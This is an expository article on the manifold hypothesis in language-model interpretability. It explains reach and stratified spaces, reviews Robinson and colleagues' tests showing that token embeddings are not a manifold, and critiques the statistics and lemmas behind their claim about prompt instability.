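# Manifold assumptions in methods for explaining neural network behaviour

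## What it means for a network's representations to form a smooth surface

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and computes its output from the last one. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, so researchers who want to explain a network's behaviour often study where these points lie. Many assume that the points lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, which is called the manifold hypothesis. This assumption lets researchers use tools from differential geometry and dynamical systems, such as tangent planes, shortest paths and trajectories.

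Several accounts of how language models work rest on the manifold hypothesis. Some are meant to explain prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Whether such an account holds depends on which set of points is smooth, and papers are often imprecise about this.

### From a prompt to a set of vectors

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding, in a table. The embedding for "France" is the same in every prompt.

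GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position and then passes all five vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

Here the hidden state h(ℓ), also called an activation, is the vector that the model holds for one position after layer ℓ. The sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that its value at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into one score per vocabulary item. The model turns the scores into probabilities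 and draws the next token from them.

There are three sets of points to distinguish. The first is GPT-2's embedding table, which contains 50,257 points. The second is the set of hidden states that can occur at a given layer. It is much larger but still finite, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which allows roughly 10^4814 prompts. The third is the full 768-dimensional activation space, which contains the other two and consists almost entirely of points the model never produces. Calling either of the first two sets a manifold means that some manifold passes through or near its points, since a finite set of points is not literally a surface.

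### A circle, a figure of eight, and a sheet with a line attached

A manifold is a set that, near every point, looks like flat space of the same dimension. A circle is a manifold because any small enough piece of it looks like a straight line. Its local dimension, the number of independent directions in which it extends near a point, is therefore 1 everywhere. The tangent direction at a point runs along the circle, and the normal direction is perpendicular to it, along the radius. A 10-dimensional surface in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would have 10 tangent directions and 758 normal directions at each point. Curvature is the rate at which the tangent direction turns, which for a circle of radius r is 1/r. A geodesic is a locally shortest path that stays on the manifold, such as an arc of a circle.

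A figure of eight is smooth everywhere except at its crossing, where four arms meet and don't look like a single line at any magnification. Such a point is called a singularity. A cusp, where a curve comes to a sharp point and turns back, is another kind of singularity.

Gluing one end of a line to the middle of a flat sheet produces a set whose local dimension is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the line. At the join, the set resembles neither. Such a set is a stratified space, which consists of manifold pieces, possibly of different dimensions, that meet along lower-dimensional pieces. The figure of eight is another example. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) notes that smoothness and positive reach commonly fail on stratified spaces, so methods built for manifolds do not automatically work on them.

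The most important of these notions here is reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the set has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. According to *Adaptive Manifold Clustering* (2019), a smooth closed surface can have a small reach either because it bends sharply or because it has a bottleneck, where two parts that are far apart along the surface nearly touch. A peanut-shaped curve with a waist 0.1 wide has a reach of at most 0.05, however gently it bends. A figure of eight has reach zero, because some points arbitrarily close to the crossing are midway between two arms and so have no single nearest point.

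Reach determines how far one can trust a flat approximation. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) quotes a formula by the mathematician Herbert Federer which implies that, on a set of reach τ, a point at distance s from a given point lies at most s²/(2τ) from the tangent plane at the given point. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 leaves the tangent by 0.005. With a reach of 0.05, the same step could leave it by 0.1, the full length of the step, so the bound no longer restricts where the new point lies relative to the tangent plane.

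### Four claims

Work on the geometry of language models moves between four claims, sometimes within a page:

- (a) The network is a smooth function on the whole activation space.
- (b) The token embeddings lie on or near a manifold.
- (c) The hidden states that occur in use lie on or near a manifold.
- (d) One concept, such as temperature or the day of the week, varies along a curve or surface in activation space.

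Claim (a) has been proved, at least for ordinary transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer is a real-analytic function of its input embeddings, meaning that near every input it equals its Taylor series. This is stronger than smoothness. The proof requires the nonlinear functions inside the feed-forward parts to be analytic, and all 18 well-known models in the paper's survey met this condition.

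But seven of those 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, where the claim fails for a different reason. Such a model scores many small subnetworks ("experts") for each input and runs only the k with the highest scores. Where two experts tie for the last place, an arbitrarily small change in the input swaps one for the other and the output jumps. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the function is smooth inside each region where the chosen experts stay the same, so (a) holds only within those regions. The boundaries between regions have zero volume, but the paper also proves that an input under continual random perturbation almost surely hits one in finite time.

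Even if (a) holds without exception, it does not imply the other three claims, because they concern where the points are, and (a) concerns only what the network does to a point at a given location.

Token embeddings are rows of a table, and nothing requires them to form a smooth surface. They could be scattered at random or arranged in a figure of eight, and the function that acts on them would be exactly as smooth as before. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) distinguishes the whole embedding space, which is trivially a manifold, from the subset occupied by the tokens, which may not be. Its statistical test rejects the hypothesis that this subset is a manifold in all four models examined.

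Claim (c) does not follow from the fact that hidden states are outputs of a smooth function, because such outputs need not form a smooth surface. The map t → (sin t, sin 2t) is analytic, but as t goes once around a circle, the output traces a figure of eight, passing through the origin at both t = 0 and t = π. The map t → (t², t³) turns a straight line into a curve with a cusp. The set of all inputs that produce a given output can also fail to be smooth. *Solution manifold and Its Statistical Applications* (2020) gives the example of contour lines of a smooth probability density, some of which do not have positive reach. If the density has two peaks, the contour at the height of the saddle point between them is a figure of eight.

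The main theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues establishes that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. This does not rule out a crossing, because a finite set of distinct points can still lie along its arms. Among the closest final-layer pairs they found were snippets of code that differed only in trailing line breaks, at distances of 1.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.15 in Mistral-7B. These distances confirm that the points are distinct but do not determine the shape they form.

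Claim (d) could fail even in a perfectly smooth network, which could store the seven weekdays as seven tight clumps with nothing in between. Claim (d) could also hold for weekdays while (c) fails for hidden states in general, just as a smooth circle can lie on the sheet in the sheet-with-a-line example.

Researchers often steer a model by changing a hidden state during a run to change the output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the steered state. The network still computes a smooth function of that state, so (a) covers the computation, but (c) does not because it is about states that occur in use.

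*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) states (c) with unusual care but still combines it with (b). It hypothesises that at each layer, every hidden state that any input can produce lies on a smooth, compact, connected manifold of dimension far below that of the surrounding space. The last clause of the hypothesis places the token embeddings on the layer-zero manifold, which is (b), although Mabrok's own survey of earlier work cites the finding of Robinson and colleagues against (b). The hypothesis also sets no lower limit on the manifold's reach, and without one it is true of every model with a finite context window, for reasons unrelated to language.

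### Why the hypothesis needs bounds

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. One way to construct it is to join the points in any order, round off the corners, and move one stretch aside wherever two would collide. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (Berenfeld and Hoffmann, 2019) illustrates this with a cloud of points in the plane and two smooth curves, one gentle and one convoluted, that both pass through every point. There are infinitely many more. So the statement "GPT-2's 50,257 embeddings lie on a smooth one-dimensional manifold" is true but uninformative, as is "they lie on a 768-dimensional manifold", since the whole space is one.

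The hypothesis has content only if it includes an upper bound on dimension and a lower bound on reach. Otherwise the manifold could be the whole space, or a curve that doubles back tightly to pick up stray points. Berenfeld and Hoffmann prove that the bound on reach is indispensable for one standard task, which is to estimate how densely the data cluster at a chosen point of an unknown manifold, knowing only that the density lies between a minimum and a maximum. Without that bound, the worst-case error of every possible method is at least half the gap between the minimum and maximum, however much data one collects, so no method can improve on guessing the midpoint without looking at the data.

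Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan turn the hypothesis into something testable. They consider data drawn from an unknown distribution inside a ball of radius 1, and the family of manifolds with dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ. (The volume limit matters because a long enough curve, wound like thread on a spool, can come close to everything in the ball.) The measure of fit is the mean squared distance from a random data point to the manifold. Given an error level ε, their algorithm reports one of two findings:

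1. Some manifold of dimension d, with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C, fits with error at most Cε.
2. No manifold of dimension d, with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ, fits with error at most ε/C.

C is a constant that depends only on d. At least one of the two statements is always true. Both can be true on borderline data, and then either report counts as correct. The user chooses in advance the probability that the algorithm is right, which can be any value below 1.

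The number of samples that guarantees this does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, which is good news for anyone working in 768 dimensions or more. It does depend heavily on d and τ. Up to constants and logarithms it is N/ε², where

N = V × (1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

With d = 10, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N comes to about 10^15, while GPT-2 has 50,257 embeddings. N comes from a worst-case guarantee, and easier data may need far fewer points, but it gives an idea of how weak the evidence from a finite sample is, even for a surface of modest dimension. Robinson and colleagues observe that the paper gives no values for the key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands.

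Most researchers who want a manifold use software to fit one without first testing whether it exists. Such software returns a surface either way. Robinson and colleagues discuss the example of UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data. When the data come from something other than a manifold, UMAP still produces a smooth surface instead of stopping with an error, though the surface may have extreme curvature or a very high dimension.

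Curves fitted through averages work the same way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curve that passes exactly through the average for each value of a concept, with no penalty for bending. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fits a periodic curve through seven weekday averages, so the curve closes into a loop wherever the averages lie. Because the fit is perfect by construction, it is not evidence for (d). Evidence for (d) has to come from something the fitting did not guarantee, such as the model's behaviour at points between the averages.

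### What smoothness licenses

Five kinds of inference account for most of what researchers do with a manifold once they have assumed it.

| Inference | What has to be true | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation of the network | Its derivatives change little over the step | (a) |
| Interpolation between two states | The states in between are ones the model produces | (c), or (d) for a single concept |
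| Distance along the surface | The set is connected and its reach is not too small | (b) for tokens, (c) for hidden states |
| A single dimension for the whole set | Local dimension is the same everywhere | (b) for tokens, (c) for hidden states |
| Continuous trajectories | The map is smooth and each step is small | (a), plus (c) if the path is to stay on a surface |

The Jacobian J of a function f at x is the matrix of f's first derivatives at that point. It gives the linear approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, with an error that shrinks like the square of the length of δ. Between two layers of GPT-2, at one token position, J is a 768-by-768 matrix. It describes how the later layer's hidden state responds to a small change in the earlier one in any direction, including directions in which hidden states never vary.

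(a) and (c) differ most visibly in interpolation, for example on a circle of radius 1. The points A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) are a quarter turn apart. The midpoint of the chord, the straight line between them, is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.707 from the centre and so 0.293 inside the circle. The midpoint of the arc between them is (0.707, 0.707), which is on the circle. The chord is 1.414 long, and the arc is 1.571.

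For points only 10 degrees apart, the chord's midpoint misses the circle by 0.004, which is negligible. For opposite points, the chord's midpoint is the centre, equally far from every point on the circle, and there are two possible arc midpoints because both arcs have the same length. A smooth network also returns an output at the centre, but (a) does not guarantee that this output is a sensible blend of the outputs at A and B.

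In practice, people often interpolate along many short chords. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such a procedure for hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions. It sorts the states into 5 to 10 bins by a label such as temperature or hue, averages each bin, and moves in a straight line from one average to the next. If hue lay on a perfect circle, with the states spread evenly around it and sorted into eight equal bins, each average would fall slightly inside the circle, and the path between averages would stray from it by at most about 10% of the radius. This reasoning assumes that the states lie along a circle. If the model only ever produces states near A and near B, there is no more reason to consider the arc midpoint meaningful than the chord midpoint.

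Straight lines do have a theory of their own. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a hidden state is a sparse sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Each c is a concept's direction, each a is a positive strength, and k is small compared with the number of concepts the model has. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", which might combine directions for France, capital cities and art. On this view, one changes a concept by moving along its direction, and the set of all such sums is a stratified space with many pieces. The hypothesis is therefore an alternative to both the plain form of (c) and curved versions of (d).

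Errors in distance and dimension are harder to notice because the computation still returns a number. On the peanut-shaped curve, two points on opposite sides of the waist are 0.1 apart in the plane but may be several units apart along the curve. A little noise in the data can make an algorithm connect points across the waist and return about 0.1 for the distance along the curve too. On the sheet with a line attached, a sample with half its points on each part has an average local dimension of 1.5, although the sheet has dimension 2 and the line has dimension 1.

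Some researchers treat a network's layers, or the successive tokens of a text, as steps in time, so that its representations form a trajectory. They usually measure instability with the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two infinitesimally close trajectories separate. An exponent of 0.1 per layer would multiply a tiny gap by about 3.3 over GPT-2's 12 layers. The definition takes a limit over infinitely many steps, so a figure for a network of fixed depth is a finite-time average. The definition also assumes an infinitesimal initial gap, but rewording a prompt replaces one row of the embedding table with another, and the distance between the two rows is fixed and may be large. Whether the exponent is informative about prompt sensitivity therefore depends on how well first derivatives approximate the change in the network's output over a jump of that size.

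## Testing whether token embeddings form a manifold

An embedding table is convenient for testing the manifold hypothesis because it is finite, the same for every prompt, and downloadable for any open-weight model. The general test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan lacks values for its constants, so Robinson and colleagues designed a simpler one, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. It tests each token separately, using only its distances to the other tokens. In each of the four models they examined, between 33 and 68 tokens failed the test.

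### Counting neighbours

Suppose that tokens lie evenly spread over a flat sheet. A disc of twice the radius has four times the area, so it contains about four times as many tokens. On a line, twice the radius gives twice as many, and on a manifold of dimension d it gives 2^d times as many. For small r, the number of tokens within distance r of a given token is therefore roughly

N(r) = K r^d

where K depends on how densely the tokens lie. Taking logarithms gives log N = log K + d log r, so a plot of log N against log r is a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. If 25 tokens lie within distance 1 and 100 within distance 2, the slope is log(100/25) / log(2/1) = 2.

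When the surroundings of a token change with distance, the slope changes too, as these invented counts illustrate.

| Surroundings of the token | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide flat sheet | 25 | 100 | 400 | 2, then 2 |
| Middle of a long strip | 25 | 100 | 200 | 2, then 1 |
| Thread leading to a thick cloud | 10 | 20 | 160 | 1, then 3 |

A small disc centred in the middle of a strip lies entirely inside it, so the number of tokens in the disc grows with the square of the radius. Once the disc is wider than the strip, it gains tokens only along the strip's length, and the slope of log count against log radius falls from 2 to 1. On the thread, the ball around the token contains only tokens from the thread until it reaches the cloud, where the count rises sharply.

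A line looks like a strip when every point on it has a little noise, and noise alone is a poor reason to give up on smoothness. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens come from a fiber bundle. A fiber bundle consists of a base and a copy of one fixed space, the fiber, at every point of the base. In the strip, the base is the long direction and the fiber is the short one. The fiber may stretch or bend from place to place, but its dimension stays the same. Every manifold is a fiber bundle whose fiber is a single point, so a set that is not a fiber bundle is not a manifold either.

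Their Theorem 1 describes how counts grow on such a space. Let T be a compact manifold, possibly with a boundary, from which the tokens are a random sample. Let p be a smooth map from T onto the base S whose Jacobian has rank dim S everywhere, and let T sit smoothly in the embedding space with reach τ. Then each token has a radius ρ, no larger than τ, at which the growth changes. For small r, the expected share V(r) of all tokens within distance r satisfies

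V(r) = O(r^(dim T)) if r ≤ ρ

V(r) = V(ρ) + O((r − ρ)^(dim S)) if r ≥ ρ

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". For a token in the middle of the strip, ρ is half the strip's width. The base cannot have more dimensions than T, so the growth rate may fall at ρ but may not rise. (The test treats the exponents as the slopes themselves, which is a little more than an upper bound guarantees.)

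An abrupt change of slope at small radii is evidence against a manifold near that token, and an abrupt rise in slope is also evidence against a fiber bundle. Passing both tests does not establish either structure, because a singular space can also produce well-behaved counts.

To find abrupt changes, the program estimates the slope from three neighbouring points on the curve at a time and passes the estimates to a detector with a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.001.

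### Results for four models

The four models are GPT2, Pythia6.9B, Mistral7B and Llemma7B, a model for mathematics. Llemma7B and Mistral7B use the same set of tokens. The last two columns give the typical estimate of local dimension on each side of the change in slope.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle, smaller radii | Reject fiber bundle, larger radii | Dimension, smaller radii | Dimension, larger radii |
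|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | over 1,000,000 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 2 |

The rejections make up 0.10% to 0.14% of each vocabulary. These irregular tokens are varied. GPT2's include "Xan", "chemist", "laughable" and "Disney", Llemma7B's include "clojure", "porque" and "Leopold", and Pythia6.9B's include "psychotic", "1990" and "ucky". Robinson and colleagues point out that many are word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. About two thirds of GPT2's 68 irregular tokens can only begin a word, but such tokens are very common in its vocabulary as a whole.

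Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but the published lists of their irregular tokens share no legible token. The lists identify a few tokens only by their script, such as Cyrillic, so those could overlap. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training affects each model's embedding table in a distinctive way.

### How much a rejection proves

If every neighbourhood in GPT2 were perfectly smooth, testing 50,257 tokens at a significance level of 0.001 would still produce about 50 rejections by chance. Testing 32,016 tokens would produce about 32. The reported counts are not far above these, at 68 and 54 for the larger vocabularies and 33 and 40 for the smaller ones.

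The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.001/n, where n is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.001/(n − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For GPT2 the first threshold is about 0.00000002. They write that they applied the correction to the p-values and then reported rejections at 0.001. The lists in their appendix contain values from 0.000000004 up to 0.00099. If these values are corrected, all 195 rejections are strong evidence. If they are uncorrected, the method would leave only one rejection, for the token "clojure" in Llemma7B. Chance would still not explain all the small values, since six of Llemma7B's are below 0.00001 and only about 0.3 would be expected by chance. But the number of rejections is close enough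 to the chance level that a replication should report both corrected and uncorrected values.

A genuine rejection can also have causes other than a singularity. The theorem is about small radii, where there are few tokens to count, so in practice the test uses larger radii, at which factors besides dimension, such as density, affect the count. Suppose a token is at the centre of a sparse patch of a flat sheet, with 100 tokens within distance 1 and five times that density further out. Within distance 1.2 there are 100 + 5 × 100 × (1.2² − 1) = 320 tokens. The slope jumps from 2 to log(320/100) / log(1.2) = 6.4, although the sheet has dimension 2 throughout. A smooth density that rises almost as steeply would satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

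Curvature also affects the slope. On a circle of radius 1, whose reach is 1, the slope rises from 1 at tiny radii to 1.10 at r = 1, because straight-line distance cuts across the curve. Beyond the reach it rises much faster, to 1.84 at r = 1.8. The test therefore needs radii below the reach, but nobody knows the reach of an embedding table, and Robinson and colleagues chose a value by inspecting the plots. If that value is too high, a smooth surface with tight bends will fail the test.

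They seem to have become more cautious about calling the set of tokens "provably" not a fiber bundle, as they did in an early abstract. In the published abstract, they write that the evidence suggests this, and they describe the null hypothesis as a "relatively flat and smooth structure" around the token. Their conference poster lists a boundary point, along with cusps and changes of dimension, as evidence against a manifold. A token near the edge of a flat sheet could therefore be irregular in their sense without any bend or crossing nearby.

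### Does the table have a single dimension?

The better argument against a manifold is that local dimension varies across the embedding table. In principle, one true singularity would be enough to rule out a manifold, but there are doubts about individual tokens. A finite vocabulary has dimension zero, so the argument from varying dimension applies to the larger set from which the tokens are assumed to be sampled.

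*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) estimated the dimension near every token of GPT2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B by fitting a straight line to a middle stretch of the count curve. In GPT2, the median dimension is 15.8 for the 1,694 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the other 48,563. The later poster labels the peaks in GPT2's distribution, from numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions at the low end, through whole English words, to mostly word fragments at the high end.

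A gap between 16 and 498 is far too wide to be sampling error, and a surface of constant dimension could produce it only if the density were very uneven. The gap is therefore good evidence that GPT2's token embeddings do not lie on a single such surface. It is weaker evidence of singularities, because two smooth pieces that never touch, one for numbers and one for everything else, would give the same figures. Robinson, Dey and Sweet argue that the dimension changes within a connected piece, but they identify the pieces from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing of the data that can merge or split clusters.

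In the other two models, dimension varies less across most tokens. Half of Llemma7B's tokens without digits have dimensions between 9.4 and 11.2, and half of Mistral7B's have dimensions between 5.1 and 6.1. The exceptions include a small cluster of non-printing characters and many of the tokens with digits, of which Llemma7B has only 44 and Mistral7B 31. Nearly half of the tokens with digits have no close neighbours, and Robinson and colleagues note that the distance along the surface from such an isolated token to any other is infinite.

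The largest estimates are also probably not dimensions in any useful sense. With a slope of 498, the count goes from 10 tokens to GPT2's whole vocabulary while the radius grows by 1.7%, so nearly all the tokens are about equally far from the centre. Distances between independent random vectors in 768 dimensions also typically vary by only 2 or 3%, so a slope in the hundreds suggests a diffuse cloud more than a surface. Llemma7B's figure of over a million cannot be a dimension, since its embedding space has only 4,096 dimensions.

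That figure comes from a nearly vertical stretch at the start of Llemma7B's curves. Robinson, Dey and Sweet noticed that a token's nearest 100 or so neighbours are all equally far from it, suspected that rounding of the coordinates was responsible, and left them out. In a paper the following year, Robinson, Dey and a different co-author interpreted the same stretch as a high-dimensional sphere around each token. The explanation matters because the 2024 estimates depend on which part of the curve one fits. Robinson, Dey and Sweet started at 10 tokens for GPT2, 100 for Llemma7B and 150 for Mistral7B, and they describe the choice of starting point as delicate. They checked the method on circles, spheres and discs, where its medians were close to the true values of 1 and 2, but these checks do not show how well it works at dimension 10 or 500.

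### Words with several meanings

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) proposed in *Topology of Word Embeddings* that words with several meanings make singularities in an embedding table unavoidable. The vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but these two should be far from each other. If all possible meanings form a smooth manifold, a table with one vector per word has to glue several distant points of that manifold together at "mole". The result is a pinched manifold, in which several sheets meet at one point. Removing that point splits its neighbourhood into as many pieces as the word has meanings.

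To test this, Jakubowski and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of a word, recorded only the direction to each one, and measured how strongly these directions split into clusters. They used fastText, a method that assigns one fixed vector to each word. For 100 words from a standard test set, this score had a correlation of 0.424 with the number of meanings people distinguish, explaining about 18% of the variance. The correlation varied with the size of the neighbourhood, from zero with 10 neighbours to 0.333 with 100. For 62,049 words, the correlation with the number of meanings listed in WordNet, a lexical database, was 0.085, explaining less than 1% of the variance. They attribute the drop to their small training corpus and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between meanings.

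Robinson and colleagues also attribute their irregular tokens to multiple meanings. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But most common English words have more than one meaning, so a few examples show little unless such words are rarer among the tokens that pass the test. The lists of irregular tokens also include "Leopold" and "handwritten". In a plot of Mistral7B's embedding table, the poster gives the suffix "ly" as an example of a token with many meanings, but "ly" is not among the model's 40 rejected tokens.

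The difference between Llemma7B and Mistral7B is harder to explain by words having multiple meanings. Those meanings don't depend on the model, so if they were the main cause of irregularity, two models with identical vocabularies should share many irregular tokens, but these two appear to share almost none.

The test would also miss points where several sheets of the same dimension meet, because the count around such a point grows at the ordinary rate. At the crossing of two straight lines, the total length within distance r is 4r, so the slope is 1, as on a single line. A word like "mole" would therefore fail the test only if its meanings had neighbourhoods of different dimensions, like a line that meets a plane. The test would be more likely to reject the word's neighbours. For a token on one of two perpendicular lines, at distance 0.1 from the crossing, the slope is 1 until r reaches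 0.1 and then averages 1.9 up to r = 0.2.

Robinson and colleagues write that fiber bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, which they consider consistent with this explanation. But their table lists 10 rejections at larger radii and 13 at smaller ones.

### Recovering the geometry from a model's answers

All of these tests require access to the embedding table, which companies with closed models do not publish. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) describe a method that works without it. For each token, they clear the context and send a prompt made up of a fixed prefix and that token. They repeat this often enough to estimate the ℓ highest probabilities at each of the first m positions of the response. These mℓ numbers are the token's new coordinates.

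Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. Suppose the tokens lie inside a smooth compact manifold of dimension d, and the embedding space has D dimensions. If 2d is less than m times the smaller of ℓ and D, and m is no larger than the context window, then for almost every smooth model and almost every choice of measurement, the new coordinates preserve the topology of the set of tokens. This includes its dimensions, separate pieces and crossings, but not distances. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here and does not guarantee the result for any particular trained model.

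For Llemma-7B they used d = 28, twice the largest dimension they had found at larger radii. With m = 30 and ℓ = 3, the condition becomes 56 < 90. Collecting the answers for all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a laptop.

The dimensions estimated from the answers are typically about 10. They agree well with those at larger radii in the original table but do not resemble those at smaller radii. The isolated tokens also have lower estimated dimensions than the rest, though random sampling pulls their estimates towards the middle. The comparison covers only dimension, so it does not show that the whole topology is preserved.

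The test for irregular tokens relies on corners in the count curves, which are no longer clearly visible in the recovered coordinates. Robinson, Dey and Kushner conclude that the small-radius structure is mostly noise and has little influence on the model's answers. If this is also true of GPT2 and Mistral7B, the structure behind the 13 fiber bundle rejections at smaller radii may have little effect on what those models write.

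### Other tests for singularities

Statisticians have developed other tests, some of which avoid the problems above. The HADES algorithm (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) projects the points near each data point onto their main directions and measures how far they are from filling a flat disc evenly. It can detect two crossing lines, which counting misses, because their points leave most of the disc empty. Lim and colleagues prove that, given enough data, it detects crossings of two manifolds of equal dimension with high probability.

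HADES can also test a whole dataset. On a manifold, the p-values of all the points should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while singularities produce a cluster near 0. In sets of 8,000 artificial points, a score based on this cluster separated manifolds from singular spaces perfectly. Lim and colleagues also ran HADES on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so testing a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens should be feasible. *Peel neighborhoods* (2026), which introduces a rival score, reports that a handful of outliers can bias HADES. Like the counting test, HADES is also sensitive to uneven density.

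*Exploring Singularities in Data with the Graph Laplacian* (Andersson and Avelin, 2023) addresses the confusion between edges and crossings by comparing a simple linear function's value at each point with its average over nearby points. Inside a smooth region, the difference is close to zero. Near a singularity, it follows a curve whose shape differs between edges, crossings of two surfaces, and places where the edge of one surface touches another. To address the choice of radius, *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) proposes Euclidicity, a score that combines many neighbourhood sizes and varies less from point to point than a score with a single fixed size.

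Another option is to test for a class of shapes that may have singularities. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) does this for solution sets of polynomial equations, with limits on their dimension and degree, and gives a guarantee in the style of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) continues this line of work. Without such limits, the alternative to a manifold becomes too easy to satisfy. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, prove that for any finite sequence of positive whole-number slopes, some stratified space has a point whose count curve follows it. They present this as support for the approach, but it also means that no count curve of this kind could refute the claim that tokens form a stratified space.

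### Replications and newer models

Curry and colleagues also come closest to replicating the counting method, though not on a language model. They trained a small transformer to collect coins in a video game while avoiding spotlights, and examined the vectors its first transformer block produced for about 4,500 game images. These vectors are hidden states, not entries in an embedding table. In four of the eight count curves they plotted, the slope falls and then rises again, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle. Estimated dimensions ranged from 6 to 45 when they fixed the range of radii, but almost none exceeded 21 when they fixed the range of counts instead. Images with many spotlights tended to have higher estimates. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same method first to an artificial room with a corridor, where the dimension should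 drop from 2 to 1, and then to a trained agent.

Lee (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, confirms with a different measure that dimension varies from token to token. Tokens with low dimension, unlike those with high dimension, often belong to clusters with a coherent meaning. Lee also finds that a given token has a similar dimension across models. The irregular tokens, by contrast, hardly overlap between models, which suggests that variation in dimension is the more reproducible finding.

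Other papers have begun to build on this result. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) models embeddings as lying near small pieces of manifold, or unions of several pieces, instead of one global surface. *Universal topological statistics on triangulated singular spaces* (2026) lists token embeddings, images and single-cell data as cases where researchers have found singularities.

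As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The four original models date from 2019 to 2023, and none has much more than 7 billion parameters. Computing time does not explain the lack of a rerun, since Robinson and colleagues needed about 12 hours per model on an ordinary desktop processor, almost all of it to compute distances between tokens.

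## Whether irregular tokens make a model's answers unstable

Robinson and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from their test. When two prompts have the same meaning and one contains an irregular token, they expect the response to that prompt to be less stable. They offer this as a partial explanation of prompt sensitivity. The argument has four steps:

1. Some tokens are irregular, so the set T from which the tokens come is probably not a manifold.
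2. Making the prompt longer does not reliably remove the irregularity (Lemma 1).
3. Under stated conditions, the irregularity survives into the model's output (Theorem 2).
4. Therefore a prompt with an irregular token gets a less stable answer than an equivalent prompt without one.

Steps 2 and 3 have flaws that can be partly fixed. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, and nobody seems to have tested it.

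### Longer prompts and the dogbone space

The product X × Y of two sets consists of all pairs with one member from each. For example, the product of a line and a circle is a cylinder. A prompt of w tokens is a point in the product of w copies of T, written T^w.

According to Lemma 1, if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is one too. Robinson and colleagues apply it with X = T^(w−1) and Y = T. If T is not a manifold, then T^(w−1) and T^w cannot both be manifolds, so T^w is a manifold for at most every other prompt length w.

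Lemma 1 is false as stated. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing took ordinary three-dimensional space and shrank each of a tangled family of arcs to a point. The result, called the dogbone space, is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The proof of Lemma 1 does not cover such cases because it treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a smooth map between manifolds, which already assumes that Y is a manifold. The conclusion about prompt lengths also fails for the dogbone space. If any power of the space is a manifold, so is every higher power, because the lower power looks like flat space near each point and so includes the line needed to make its product with another copy a manifold.

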